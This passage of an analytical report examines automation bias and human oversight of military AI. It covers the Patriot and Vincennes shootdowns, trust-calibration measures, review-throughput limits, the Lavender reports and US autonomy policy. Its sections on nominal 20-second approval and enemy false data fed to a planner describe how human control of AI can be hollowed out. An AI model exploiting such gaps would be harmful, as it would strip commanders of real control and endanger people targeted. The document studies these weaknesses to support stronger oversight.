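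Lushenko concludes that officers do not defer uncritically to machines, but his results establish only that they discriminate between systems on paper. An officer who rates a system at leisure may treat it differently when tired and pressed for time. Lushenko also warns in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies...* (2023) that officers may approve systems they do not trust. If officers trust the most accurate systems most, Lyell and Coiera's review suggests that they are most likely to miss those systems' rare errors.

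Experienced pilots make the same mistakes as students, so the mechanisms found in students probably apply to officers too, but the students' error rates do not. Rates vary widely even among civilians, who changed their answers far more often in Holbrook and colleagues' simulated kill decisions, perhaps because they saw each image for less than a second. Identifying an aircraft in ten seconds also resembles an air-defence operator's job more than a commander's choice between three plans.

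### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On 23 March 2003, a US Army Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*, the battery had mistaken the aircraft for an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. On 2 April, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. By Breaking Defense's count, two of the 11 Patriot launches in the war hit allied aircraft. That is 18 per cent, the same figure that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable.

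The Tornado's loss began when Patriot's software wrongly classified the aircraft as a missile. The aircraft's identification friend or foe (IFF) transponder, which answers a coded radio query, had failed. FlightGlobal (2004) reports that investigators suspected a power fault and that the aircrew had no sign of the failure. The British defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that the Patriot battery had followed its self-defence rules and that no single cause was to blame.

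The British inquiry also listed "autonomous Patriot battery operation" as a contributory factor, according to Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Panavia Tornado GR Mk 4A ZG710, Sunday 23 March 2003*. "Autonomous" here means that the battery was working apart from the wider air-defence network, not that it fired without people. Its communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew had fewer ways to check Patriot's output.

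The display was also cluttered and gave no immediate feedback, according to a presentation published by MIT OpenCourseWare (2004), which adds that simulators did not prepare crews for false targets. Training was also narrow in other ways. An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) says that officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to follow other air traffic had "atrophied".

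*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) reports that Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, and that critics faulted the training for relying on rote drills. Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War also encouraged crews to trust it. In some of the 2003 incidents the system was in a semi-automatic mode, and a person confirmed the launch against a misidentified target. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for 35 years, argues in a 2017 paper for CNAS, a Washington think tank, that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

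Automation bias explains this arrangement better than it explains the crew's decision to fire on the Tornado that night. The crew saw what looked like a missile coming at them, received no reply identifying it as friendly and had no data link to consult. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the US investigation found they had followed existing procedures. To call their decision biased, one would have to identify evidence that a more sceptical crew could have found in the time available, and there was probably little.

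The number of flights also played a part. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, pointed out that about 60 American and allied batteries were operating among some 41,000 coalition flights. With so many chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft, even a very rare failure was likely to happen. The board still criticised the system's heavy automation. SpaceNews reports that the board wanted operators to play a greater part in choosing targets, and that it also blamed poor identification equipment and the failure to combine data from different sensors.

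### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system can work much like Patriot, even launching missiles without human input, but the US Navy trained its crews to make more of the decisions themselves.

Aegis worked correctly and tracked the airliner climbing after take-off, but members of the crew reported a military aircraft descending towards the ship. The crew were under extreme stress. Vincennes was fighting Iranian boats, intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the Stark, the year before.

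Accounts differ on how the crew went wrong. *What is Human in Judgment?* says they rejected a correct identification from Aegis, which would make this a case of disuse. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* says only that they did not seem to recognise the information. The second version is more cautious and better fits the Navy's own inquiry, which concluded that some crew members had unconsciously distorted the data to fit an attack they already expected. The inquiry called this "scenario fulfillment". It differs from disuse because misreading a display does not involve deciding to distrust it.

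The display may have made the mistake easier to make. Crew members had to work out whether an aircraft was climbing or descending from changing altitude figures on smaller displays. Admiral William Crowe, then the most senior US officer, recommended that the Navy look for a way to show this on the ship's large screens.

| | Patriot and the Tornado | Vincennes and Flight 655 |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | Classified an aircraft as a missile | Tracked a climbing airliner correctly |
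| Interface | Cluttered, with little immediate feedback | No sign on the large screens of climb or descent |
| Training and doctrine | Automatic engagement by default, fast drills | Crew expected to identify aircraft themselves |
| What the crew expected | Missiles | An air attack |

More human control would have improved the Patriot crew's chances only if it had also given them better information. The Vincennes crew had both control and the right information, and they still fired. Automation bias is a poor explanation for that decision, since following the machine would probably have saved the airliner.

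### Does long use wear judgement away?

Bainbridge warned in 1983 that operators get out of practice while automation runs well, and officers could likewise lose the judgement they need to recognise bad advice. *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) makes this argument about commanders' *coup d'œil*, the Prussian theorist Clausewitz's term for the ability to see quickly what matters in a confused situation. Commanders develop this ability by making judgements for themselves. If they defer to a machine instead, they get less practice, find it harder to tell when the machine is wrong, and so defer to it more.

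Brittain-Hale and Soldaat support this by claiming that people accept 60 to 80 per cent of automated recommendations even when these are demonstrably wrong. That cannot be a general rate, because the cadets followed wrong advice in about 8 per cent of cases. Even if it were, it would only measure how much people rely on machines at one moment, which does not establish that their judgement had got worse.

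Better evidence comes from medicine. In 2025 Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before it was introduced and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The fall is large for a period of months. But the study was not a randomised trial, and the later patients may have differed from the earlier ones. Spotting a growth on a screen is also a narrower skill than judging a battle.

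*AI Safety and Automation Bias* raises the same worry about airline pilots. The Patriot officers did lose skills, according to the Army, but they lost them because the Army trained them mainly to counter ballistic missiles. Their case is therefore better evidence that soldiers forget what they don't practise than that automation erodes their skills.

Some findings suggest the opposite. The cadets knew more about AI than the civilians and followed its mistakes less often, and in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment the people with the most AI background were the least likely to change their answers. Neither result is strong evidence about dependence, because knowing about AI is different from leaving the planning to it every day for five years. Software could also give officers more practice if they used it to fight twenty wargames a year instead of two.

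The argument also fails to distinguish between two groups of officers. A major who planned by hand for ten years may lose some of her skill, while a lieutenant who has always had planning software may never acquire it. Studies of experienced professionals, like the one in Poland, can detect only the loss of skill. No published study appears to have followed either group and tested how many faults they find in a plan without the software. Results in daily work would be a poor substitute for such a test, because the software may improve faster than its users' skills decline. A headquarters could then make better decisions every year and still be unable to plan a supply run when an enemy jams its network.

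## How can an officer's trust be matched to the machine's reliability?

An officer who accepts 35 bad route changes and rejects 19 good ones will not do much better just by trusting her planner more or less, because she would then accept more bad changes or reject more good ones. She has to get better at telling good changes from bad ones, and a unit that wants to help her needs a way to measure whether she can.

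### Trust and reliance

Most research on the subject builds on Lee and See's 2004 account. They define trust as an attitude, roughly the expectation that a machine will help a person reach her goal when the outcome is uncertain and she has something to lose. Reliance is the action she then takes, such as sending the tankers down the recommended road. Her trust is calibrated if it matches what the machine can do. Her trust can rest on the machine's purpose, the process by which it works or its past performance.

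*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) explains that, in this tradition, the machine's trustworthiness must also cause the officer's trust. A captain who trusts a reliable planner only because her colonel likes it has the right amount of trust for a poor reason. She would probably trust it just as much after an update made it worse.

How much an officer trusts a system often differs from how much they rely on it. An officer may distrust the planner but use it because the column has to leave in ten minutes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which people's stated reliance on an AI system explained only 18 per cent of the variation in how often they followed its advice. Average trust scores can also obscure differences between groups. The West Point cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as civilians,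 but Kahn and colleagues found almost the same average trust in AI in both groups, at 0.61 for cadets and 0.59 for civilians on a scale from 0 to 1. Their answers to individual questions differed much more. For example, more cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while more civilians agreed than disagreed.

### Two shares instead of one score

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a measure based on behaviour. The officer decides alone, sees the machine's advice and decides again. Cases in which the machine agrees with her first answer don't count, because nobody can tell whether she then relied on the machine or on herself. The remaining cases give two shares:

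Relative AI reliance = cases where she was wrong and rightly adopted correct advice ÷ all cases where she was wrong and the advice was correct

Relative self-reliance = cases where she was right and rightly resisted wrong advice ÷ all cases where she was right and the advice was wrong

Suppose the supply officer makes 200 choices between two roads.

| First answer and advice | Cases | Right in the end |
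|---|---|---|
| Both right | 130 | 130 |
| Officer wrong, advice right | 40 | 30 |
| Officer right, advice wrong | 20 | 8 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 200 | 168 |

Her relative AI reliance is 30 out of 40, or 0.75, and her relative self-reliance is 8 out of 20, or 0.40. She over-relied on the machine, giving up 12 of the 20 right answers that it contradicted. A commander who saw only that her accuracy rose from 75 per cent to 84 would miss this and call the software a success. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if the person with the machine does better than either could alone. She falls just short of that standard, because the machine alone would have been right 170 times, or 85 per cent.

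Another officer might also end up at 84 per cent by adopting correct advice in only 18 of the 40 cases and resisting wrong advice in all 20. If choosing a bad road does five times as much harm as missing a better one, her mistakes add up to 70 units of harm and his to 22. She needs help spotting bad advice. He already rejects all of it, but needs a reason to accept more of the good advice.

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on the subject and found that 16 reported the accuracy of final decisions, which cannot distinguish between these two officers. Ten used relative AI reliance. The shares leave out the ten cases in which the machine confirmed the officer's mistake, even though its agreement gave her the least reason to look again. They also cannot reach 1 if some of the machine's errors are random, because nothing on the screen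 distinguishes those errors from good advice.

### Displaying the machine's confidence

A planning system can attach a percentage to each route it recommends. The percentages are calibrated if the routes it rates at 80 per cent are right about 80 per cent of the time. The officer can then check only the routes with low scores.

People respond to confidence scores, but not always usefully. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, had 131 students choose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 search missions. An aid recommended one vehicle and was right 75 per cent of the time. About half the students also saw whether the aid was "somewhat" or "highly" confident. When it was less confident, these students rejected more of its wrong advice but also more of its right advice, and they took longer. Overall, the labels made no measurable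 difference. In an older study by McGuirl and Sarter, pilots with a confidence display showed less automation bias in icing conditions, but many rejected everything with a low score.

A low confidence score helps only if the officer has knowledge that the machine lacks. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which confidence scores did not improve decisions because the cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for people. If the planning system reports low confidence about a muddy track, the officer may be unsure about it too.

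The confidence scores themselves can be wrong. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people to identify cities from photographs with help from an AI that was right 70 per cent of the time. The AI showed one group an average confidence of 70 per cent, and showed others an average of 60 or 80. People's accuracy rose by 11.9 percentage points when the AI's confidence matched its accuracy, by 7.2 when its confidence was too high and by 6.5 when it was too low. Only 26 per cent of those with the overconfident AI noticed that it was overconfident.

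In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told people that the AI's confidence scores were too high or too low and gave them feedback on each practice task. About three-quarters then recognised the problem. They followed the overconfident AI's wrong advice less often, but they also rejected right advice more often, and their results did not improve significantly. They had started to doubt its answers as well as its scores, although the answers were as good as before.

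Long practice may work better than a warning. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, had 200 people predict whether an AI was right from its displayed confidence alone, and told them the result at once. With an overconfident AI, their accuracy rose from 55 per cent in the first ten trials to 87 per cent in the last ten of 50. Li and Steyvers model a person's belief *v* that the AI is right, given a displayed confidence *c*, as

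ln(v / (1 − v)) = b + w · ln(c / (1 − c))

*b* is the person's general trust in the AI, and *w* is how much the person relies on the score it displays. On average, people began with *b* at about 0.60 and *w* at 0.69, so they took a displayed 90 per cent to mean about 89 per cent. Each result changes *b* and *w* in proportion to how surprising it is. If a recommendation rated at 90 per cent proves wrong and the person learns at a rate of 0.18, *b* falls to 0.44 and *w* to 0.34. The person will then take the next 90 per cent to mean about 76 per cent.

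People had much more trouble with an AI that was more often wrong when it was more confident. Even late in the experiment, 44 per cent of them had not learned to read its confidence scores. The experiment was also unusually favourable to learning in other ways, because it took about nine minutes and gave immediate feedback on every answer. A supply officer may wait until morning to learn how a route turned out, and she never learns how the routes she rejected would have turned out.

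### Showing goals, reasoning and forecasts

Military designers often use the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency model, which has three levels of disclosure. For the supply column, they might look like this:

| Level | What the display adds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Goals and intentions | Tankers to arrive by 03:30; concealment matters less than time |
| 2 | Reasoning | Forest track preferred for speed; rain report from 18:00; load rating from spring |
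| 3 | Forecast | Arrival at 03:30; one chance in five that a tanker gets stuck |

In the uncrewed-vehicle experiments, the aid compared travel time, fuel use and the risk of discovery, and adjusted each for conditions such as rain. With high transparency, a graph displayed the conditions the aid had taken into account. If the aid left out the rain, the rain symbol appeared on the map but not in the graph, so an attentive person could catch the error.

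In the 2024 experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, students with this display used the advice more accurately, decided faster and reported a lower workload. Transparency therefore helped, whereas confidence labels had not. But in two of the group's earlier experiments, most of the gain came from people accepting correct advice more often, and they became more inclined to agree with the aid in general.

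In the next experiment, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025, *Adaptable Automation Transparency*) gave 73 students an aid that was right 80 per cent of the time. This time high transparency made decisions faster but not more accurate, though a pooled analysis of the group's experiments still found that it improved accuracy. When students could choose the level of detail for each mission, they asked for the fuller display 41 per cent of the time and did no better. They did not ask for it more often when a mistake would cost them more money.

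More detail also takes effort to read. The explanatory display for Army aviators increased their workload, unlike the one for the students, perhaps because the aviators had four tasks to do at once. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) cites a study in which people saw every step of a language model's work. They became more critical but also more overloaded, and the team did no better.

### Explanations

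An explanation gives reasons for one recommendation, in words or by highlighting the data behind it. Schemmer and colleagues tested highlighting with 199 people who had to spot fake hotel reviews. Half the advice was wrong by design. Highlighting the words that had influenced the AI raised the rate at which people accepted good advice (relative AI reliance) from 30 to 39 per cent, a difference of borderline significance. The rate at which they resisted bad advice (relative self-reliance) stayed at around 70 per cent.

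Newer experiments have found much the same. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations in ordinary language raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and 3.8 with another. But they did not help people correct wrong advice, which people did in 37.7 per cent of cases with explanations and 40.0 per cent without. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people became more confident but no more accurate when they saw the AI's explanation as well as its answer. They were right 49.8 per cent of the time after seeing the answer and 48.8 per cent after also seeing the explanation.

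Some explanations can make people worse at resisting bad advice. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports that explanations with examples made people more likely to switch from a wrong answer to the AI's correct one, but less likely to keep a correct answer when the AI was wrong. The likely reason is that a route planner's explanation can sound equally plausible for a good road and a bad one. An officer learns more from a statement she can check, such as "load rating last updated in April", or from a description of where the planner tends to fail. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites evidence that explanations of an AI's limits improve reliance more than general accounts of its reasoning.

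### Deciding before looking

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes a person think before she can accept an answer. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, which use checklists and planned pauses for this purpose. An officer might have to record her own choice of road before she sees the planner's recommendation, or write down one reason the recommendation could be wrong.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that such steps reduced over-reliance significantly compared with simple explanations. People liked and trusted the more effective designs less, so a unit that chose its software by asking officers which version they preferred could easily reject the safer one. The steps also mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking, so the officers most likely to accept advice without examining it may gain the least.

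Recording a choice first can also make the officer reluctant to change it. In the hotel-review experiment, people who were given no explanations kept 70 per cent of their wrong answers even after the AI gave them the right ones. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, each extra point of confidence in a first answer lowered the odds of switching to the AI's answer by about 42 per cent.

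The other drawback is that judging every change herself takes the officer time. She could make an independent judgement only when a change puts vehicles on a new road, and accept changes such as a ten-minute delay at a halt without one.

### Practising on planted errors

Instructors can plant errors in a planner's advice during training and afterwards show officers which ones they missed, giving them the prompt feedback that real operations lack. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) cites a 2003 finding that feedback about a system's limits and typical errors helps people avoid both relying on it too much and underusing it. Li and Steyvers's results fit that finding, although their participants learned to interpret a score rather than assess a road.

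The closest military evidence comes from the cadets, whose lessons on AI may have helped them resist wrong advice. But they still rejected correct advice about as often as civilians did. Training officers to resist wrong advice may therefore not help them accept correct advice, so instructors should include cases where the planner is right and the officer is likely to be wrong.

Errors planted in training exercises have to be frequent, or training takes too long. If 1 per cent of real recommendations are wrong, an officer would have to review about 2,000 of them to meet 20 errors. But an officer who has trained on a planner that fails one time in five may relax when the real one makes fifty correct recommendations in a row. She may also learn to find only the faults that her instructors thought of.

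The best way to display an AI's confidence may differ between training and work. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged whether images of blood cells were cancerous, before and after seeing the probabilities given by an AI that was 94 per cent accurate. When they later worked without the AI, only those who had seen overly cautious probabilities had become better calibrated. Even if a score of 99 per cent is accurate for the machine, a beginner who imitates that confidence may be overconfident.

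### A second opinion

A second reviewer can be another officer or a separate program that looks for reasons to reject the plan. Raees and Papangelis list second opinions among the remedies that have helped, but they base this on only two studies.

The supply officer caught 15 of 50 bad changes and rejected 19 of 950 good ones. Suppose an equally skilled colleague reviews the same changes, the two make mistakes independently, and either can veto a change. Together they would catch about 25 of the bad changes and reject about 38 of the good ones. They would reject nearly two more good changes for each additional bad one they stop, so a veto may be too strong. They could instead send a change back for another look when they disagree.

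Two officers who read the same screen will probably make some of the same mistakes, which may be why two-person crews in the flying simulator did no better than individuals. A second program has the same weakness if it works from the same road reports as the first. The second officer would add more by telephoning the engineers about the bridge while the first reads the plan.

A visible correction can also lower trust in the person corrected. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* points out that the correction shows both that the process catches mistakes and that the human adviser made one. A commander who sees software correct his supply officer may trust the process more and the officer less.

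### Time pressure, updates and false data

Under time pressure, remedies that take effect before the decision have an advantage. Training takes no time when the officer has to choose, and a colleague can check the bridge while the officer works on the decision. In earlier experiments that Tatasciore and colleagues cite, transparency didn't seem to offset the effects of high time pressure. Recording a first choice is quick for a task as simple as the cadets' aircraft identification, but choosing a supply route takes longer.

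An update can make what an officer has learned from experience out of date. If the new version's 90 per cent means what the old version's 70 did, her habits will mislead her until she has seen enough results to change them. Li and Steyvers gave each person only one kind of AI, so they did not test how well people unlearn habits formed with an earlier one. Transparency may help, because the officer can inspect the reasoning even if she doesn't know the new version's record. In an experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, which Tatasciore and colleagues describe, transparency made people less likely to reject a less reliable aid's correct advice and more likely to reject its wrong advice. It did not stop them from following a more reliable aid's wrong advice.

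False data from an enemy can defeat most on-screen remedies. If an enemy plants reports that the valley road is clear, the planner will recommend the road with high confidence, cite six reports that agree and forecast an early arrival. Every statement accurately reflects the planner's data. An officer who records her own choice before seeing the recommendation gains nothing if she has read the same reports. The remedy most likely to work is a check against a source the enemy doesn't control, such as a driver who came through the valley an hour ago.

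An enemy might also attack officers' trust in the machine. By planting a few obvious errors where officers are sure to see them, it could lead a headquarters to ignore an otherwise sound AI planner. In *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation*, Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues (2021) modelled how people decide to rely on an aid for drone searches, and used the model to predict how some kinds of intrusion would affect their trust. These predictions do not test a defence against such intrusions.

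### A test that a unit could run

Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed tested members of the public, so a unit cannot infer its own officers' rates from the results. It could measure those rates in a day with ten officers and the AI planner it uses.

1. Collect 60 past choices between two roads for which the staff now know the right answer.
2. Arrange for the planner's advice to be wrong in 12 of them, through faults such as a stale load rating, a missed landslide or a false report of the kind an enemy might send. Place most of these after a long run of good advice.
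3. Include a few cases in which the advice is right despite a visible but harmless fault. Tatasciore and colleagues did this so that people could not succeed by rejecting everything with a flaw.
4. Have each officer choose a road, see the advice and choose again, with the display and time limit of a real night.
5. Calculate relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance for the whole group.

If the officers alone are right three-quarters of the time, whatever the planner recommends, there will be about 120 cases for measuring relative AI reliance and 90 for relative self-reliance. With 90 cases, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points either way if the cases were independent, but it is somewhat larger because the same officers and roads recur.

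The test contains more bad advice than a normal night, so the unit has to adjust for that. If the planner is right with probability *q* and an officer alone with probability *h*, and their errors are independent, the expected share of right decisions in service is

q·h + q·(1 − h)·(relative AI reliance) + (1 − q)·h·(relative self-reliance)

With *q* at 0.95, *h* at 0.75 and the supply officer's shares of 0.75 and 0.40, the officer and planner together reach about 91 per cent, compared with 95 for the planner alone. Her review is worthwhile only if each bad recommendation she stops would have done at least about four times as much harm as each good one she refuses. The commander should judge whether this holds before he sees the scores. The real figure may be lower than 91 per cent, because officers tend to check less when the planner is usually right.

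Asking for a first choice may itself make officers more careful. The unit should therefore give them another set of cases with the advice on the screen from the start, and compare how often they accept the planted errors in each set. The new set should also include dangers that the planner fails to flag, since the two shares don't measure errors of omission. After each update, the unit should repeat the test with new cases. It should not grade individual officers on the results, because each will have seen only about nine cases in which she was right and the planner was wrong.

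## When does human approval amount to control?

Officers who can tell good advice from bad still have little control if the advice arrives faster than they can read it, or if refusing it would damage their careers. Armed forces often answer worries about AI by promising that a person will approve every strike, but that approval can be anything from a considered decision to a reflex.

Suppose a battalion's fuel column must use a valley road, and software searches the hills on either side through drone cameras. When the software classifies a vehicle as hostile, it proposes an artillery strike, and an officer at headquarters approves or refuses the strike.

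### What the officer needs

In *Losing the Loop*, two essays for the US National Defense University, Annett and Giordano (2026) examine how people lose their part in such decisions. They define meaningful human involvement as a sustained ability to understand, allow, challenge or override a system's output. For the officer reviewing strikes, that ability depends on six conditions.

For her approval to amount to control, an officer needs some information from outside the program. A cropped picture and a score of 91 per cent give her only the software's conclusion. She also needs to know how old the picture is, what stands next to the vehicle and whether a friendly patrol is nearby. She needs to understand the system well enough to interpret the score and to know, for example, that it sometimes misidentifies a tractor with a trailer as a towed gun. Finally, she needs enough time to use the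 information and her understanding of the system.

The officer also needs real alternatives. If she can only fire or lose the target, she can do little about her doubts. If she can also send a drone closer or hold the column at the junction for ten minutes, she can act on them. Someone has to preserve those choices earlier in the night, because a column already in the valley can't wait at the junction.

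An officer's refusal must stop the strike, and it must not count against her. A headquarters that demands a written reason for each refusal but not for approvals makes refusing harder than approving. Her responsibility should also match her power. It is fair to hold her responsible for a strike on a school if she ignored its marking on her screen, but not if someone else left it off the map.

Strength in one condition doesn't make up for weakness in another. For example, an officer who has ten minutes to study a misleading picture of the situation may only become more confident in the wrong answer.

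### Three officers and 120 proposals

Time is the easiest condition to check. Suppose three officers share the work and a proper review takes five minutes. Between them they have 180 minutes of attention in an hour, so they can review 36 proposals. In general,

minutes per proposal = 60 × officers ÷ proposals per hour

| Proposals per hour | Time for each |
|---|---|
| 24 | 7.5 minutes |
| 36 | 5 minutes |
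| 120 | 1.5 minutes |
| 540 | 20 seconds |

If the software sends 120 proposals an hour, three officers dividing the work have a minute and a half for each. If they spend five minutes on each instead, 84 proposals go unreviewed every hour, and the backlog reaches 672 after an eight-hour shift. Giving all 120 proposals five minutes each would take ten officers working without breaks.

Even 36 an hour is optimistic, because proposals arrive in bursts. If arrivals are random and review times vary widely around five minutes, the standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about seven minutes before review at 30 proposals an hour, even though the officers would be idle for a sixth of the night. At 24 an hour, the wait falls to about two minutes.

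Sorting the cases by difficulty would help. If 100 of the 120 are simple and take half a minute each, the officers have 130 minutes left for the other 20, or six and a half minutes each. But if the software does the sorting, a program that has mistaken a tractor for a gun may also classify that case as simple.

The headquarters could instead limit the software to 36 proposals an hour. If the rest need approval, an overloaded headquarters will miss targets, some of which may fire on the column. If the rest go ahead unless vetoed, it will carry out strikes that nobody has examined.

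### Lavender

The best-known account of hurried approval comes from Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published *'Lavender'* in +972 Magazine, drawing on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. They said Lavender, an AI system, had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They also said that staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found about 90 per cent correct, and that the army then allowed officers to use the lists without examining the raw intelligence behind each name.

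Abraham reported that the reviews often lasted about 20 seconds and served mainly to confirm that the target was a man. At that pace, one person could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours, compared with more than 3,000 hours at five minutes each. These figures only give a sense of scale, because Abraham did not report that every name on the list reached a strike decision.

If the 10 per cent error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people did not belong on it. Checking whether a target was male could have caught only the women among them. Giving reviewers five minutes would have helped only if they had used the time to look at the evidence. Officers also described constant pressure from above to produce more targets, which would have made it harder to refuse approval.

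The Israeli army disputes this account. In a statement the *Guardian* published, it said it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict who is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definitions.

The army and the six officers disagree about what Lavender is. The army describes a database that only cross-references sources, while the officers describe a system that marks people as militants. Their accounts of the review conflict less, because the army described what its rules require and the officers described what people did. Reviewers could habitually spend 20 seconds on a target even though the rules required an independent examination. The officers' broadly consistent accounts are substantial evidence of such a habit, but outsiders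 cannot tell how common it was without logs of the review times.

### The fighting with Iran in 2026

The evidence from the war with Iran shows that AI was available but includes very little about how people reviewed its output. Anthropic supplied its tools to the Pentagon's classified networks, including for operations against Iran, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg story from June 2026. The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* adds that US forces reportedly used Anthropic's model, Claude, for target analysis and strike planning. Neither article reports how many targets the model suggested, how long officers spent on them or how many they refused.

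A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The statement rules out a machine that fires by itself, but it would be true whether the human review was careful or took only 20 seconds.

A strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, killed an estimated 120 children. The school was next to a Revolutionary Guard naval base. The Pentagon announced an investigation. Bloomberg did not link the strike to AI in its story, and planners using an old map could make such a mistake without AI. Several targeting experts told Bloomberg that more automation might help prevent targeting errors, for example by checking a proposed target against public maps and alerting a person to anything odd.

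In the table below, "confirmed" means the government or army concerned has acknowledged the claim, "reported" means the claim comes from journalists' sources, and "disputed" means the party concerned denies it.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| The Israeli army has a system called Lavender that handles intelligence on militants | Confirmed |
| Lavender marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants | Reported; the army disputes that it uses AI to identify militants |
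| Reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on a target | Reported; disputed, since the army says analysts examine each target independently |
| About 10 per cent of Lavender's identifications were wrong | Reported |
| US forces used Claude for target analysis and strike planning against Iran | Reported |
| People made every critical decision in US operations | Official claim, without published evidence |
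| The Pentagon opened an investigation into the Minab strike | Confirmed |
| AI contributed to the Minab strike | Not established |

### American rules on weapons

The main American rule on autonomy is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designers to ensure that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force (quoted in AP, *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans*, 2026). Breaking Defense reported when the directive came out that it does not prohibit any particular weapon. People who authorise or operate such weapons must take appropriate care and follow the law of war (Garamone, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, 2023).

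The word "appropriate" gives commanders wide discretion. A commander could exercise judgement by choosing when and where to switch on a weapon that then finds its own targets. Annett and Giordano write that the directive mandates human involvement in every engagement by an AI-based system, but its wording doesn't support a claim that strong.

The directive also concerns weapon systems, and much of the software in a headquarters isn't obviously part of one. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes those that point out or rank possible targets for an operator, but a separate program that sends officers a list of suspects is harder to place. In *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, Bondar and Mande argue that people still read the directive as covering drones and munitions, although software increasingly makes the decisions that matter. They would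 extend the definition of an autonomous weapon to any software agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention.

That would close part of the gap, but their definition still applies only when no human is involved. It would probably exclude a program whose targets an officer approves after 20 seconds, which is the kind of system at issue in the Lavender dispute.

President Trump's memorandum NSPM-11, signed on 5 June 2026, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required it to review the text every year afterwards. As of early December, no revision appears to be public, so the 2023 text is the latest available. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* called for tighter definitions in the pending update because people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised".

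### American policies on speed

Other American policies from 2026 apply more widely than the directive, and most favour speed. *Speed Over Caution* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes NSPM-11 as a shift from cautious governance to rapid adoption. *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the memorandum also has an assurance pillar, which requires AI systems to be reliable, steerable and controllable. An AI planner could meet that requirement and still send three officers 120 proposals an hour.

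According to The Decoder, the Department of the Navy's new strategy adopts the judgement in the Pentagon's wider AI strategy that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not fully do what its users intend. The Decoder also reports that the Navy strategy's main measure of success is the average time from capturing new data to producing a military effect. On that measure, a five-minute review counts only as a five-minute delay, because bad strikes that the review prevents are not counted.

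The Pentagon also revised its joint targeting doctrine in April 2026 but did not publish it. The text says that a person currently initiates each action, but it anticipates systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them. It says that the speed of future war may require complete autonomy. It warns against over-reliance on AI output and keeps commanders responsible for priorities, effects and timing. According to NDTV, it calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not provide them.

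In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using counter-drone weapons. His memo probably does not weaken review, though it appears to. Executive Gov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* explains that the memo speeds up approvals for fielding equipment and leaves the rules for using it unchanged. Hegseth issued a corrected copy in November, according to Vincent's *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (2026).

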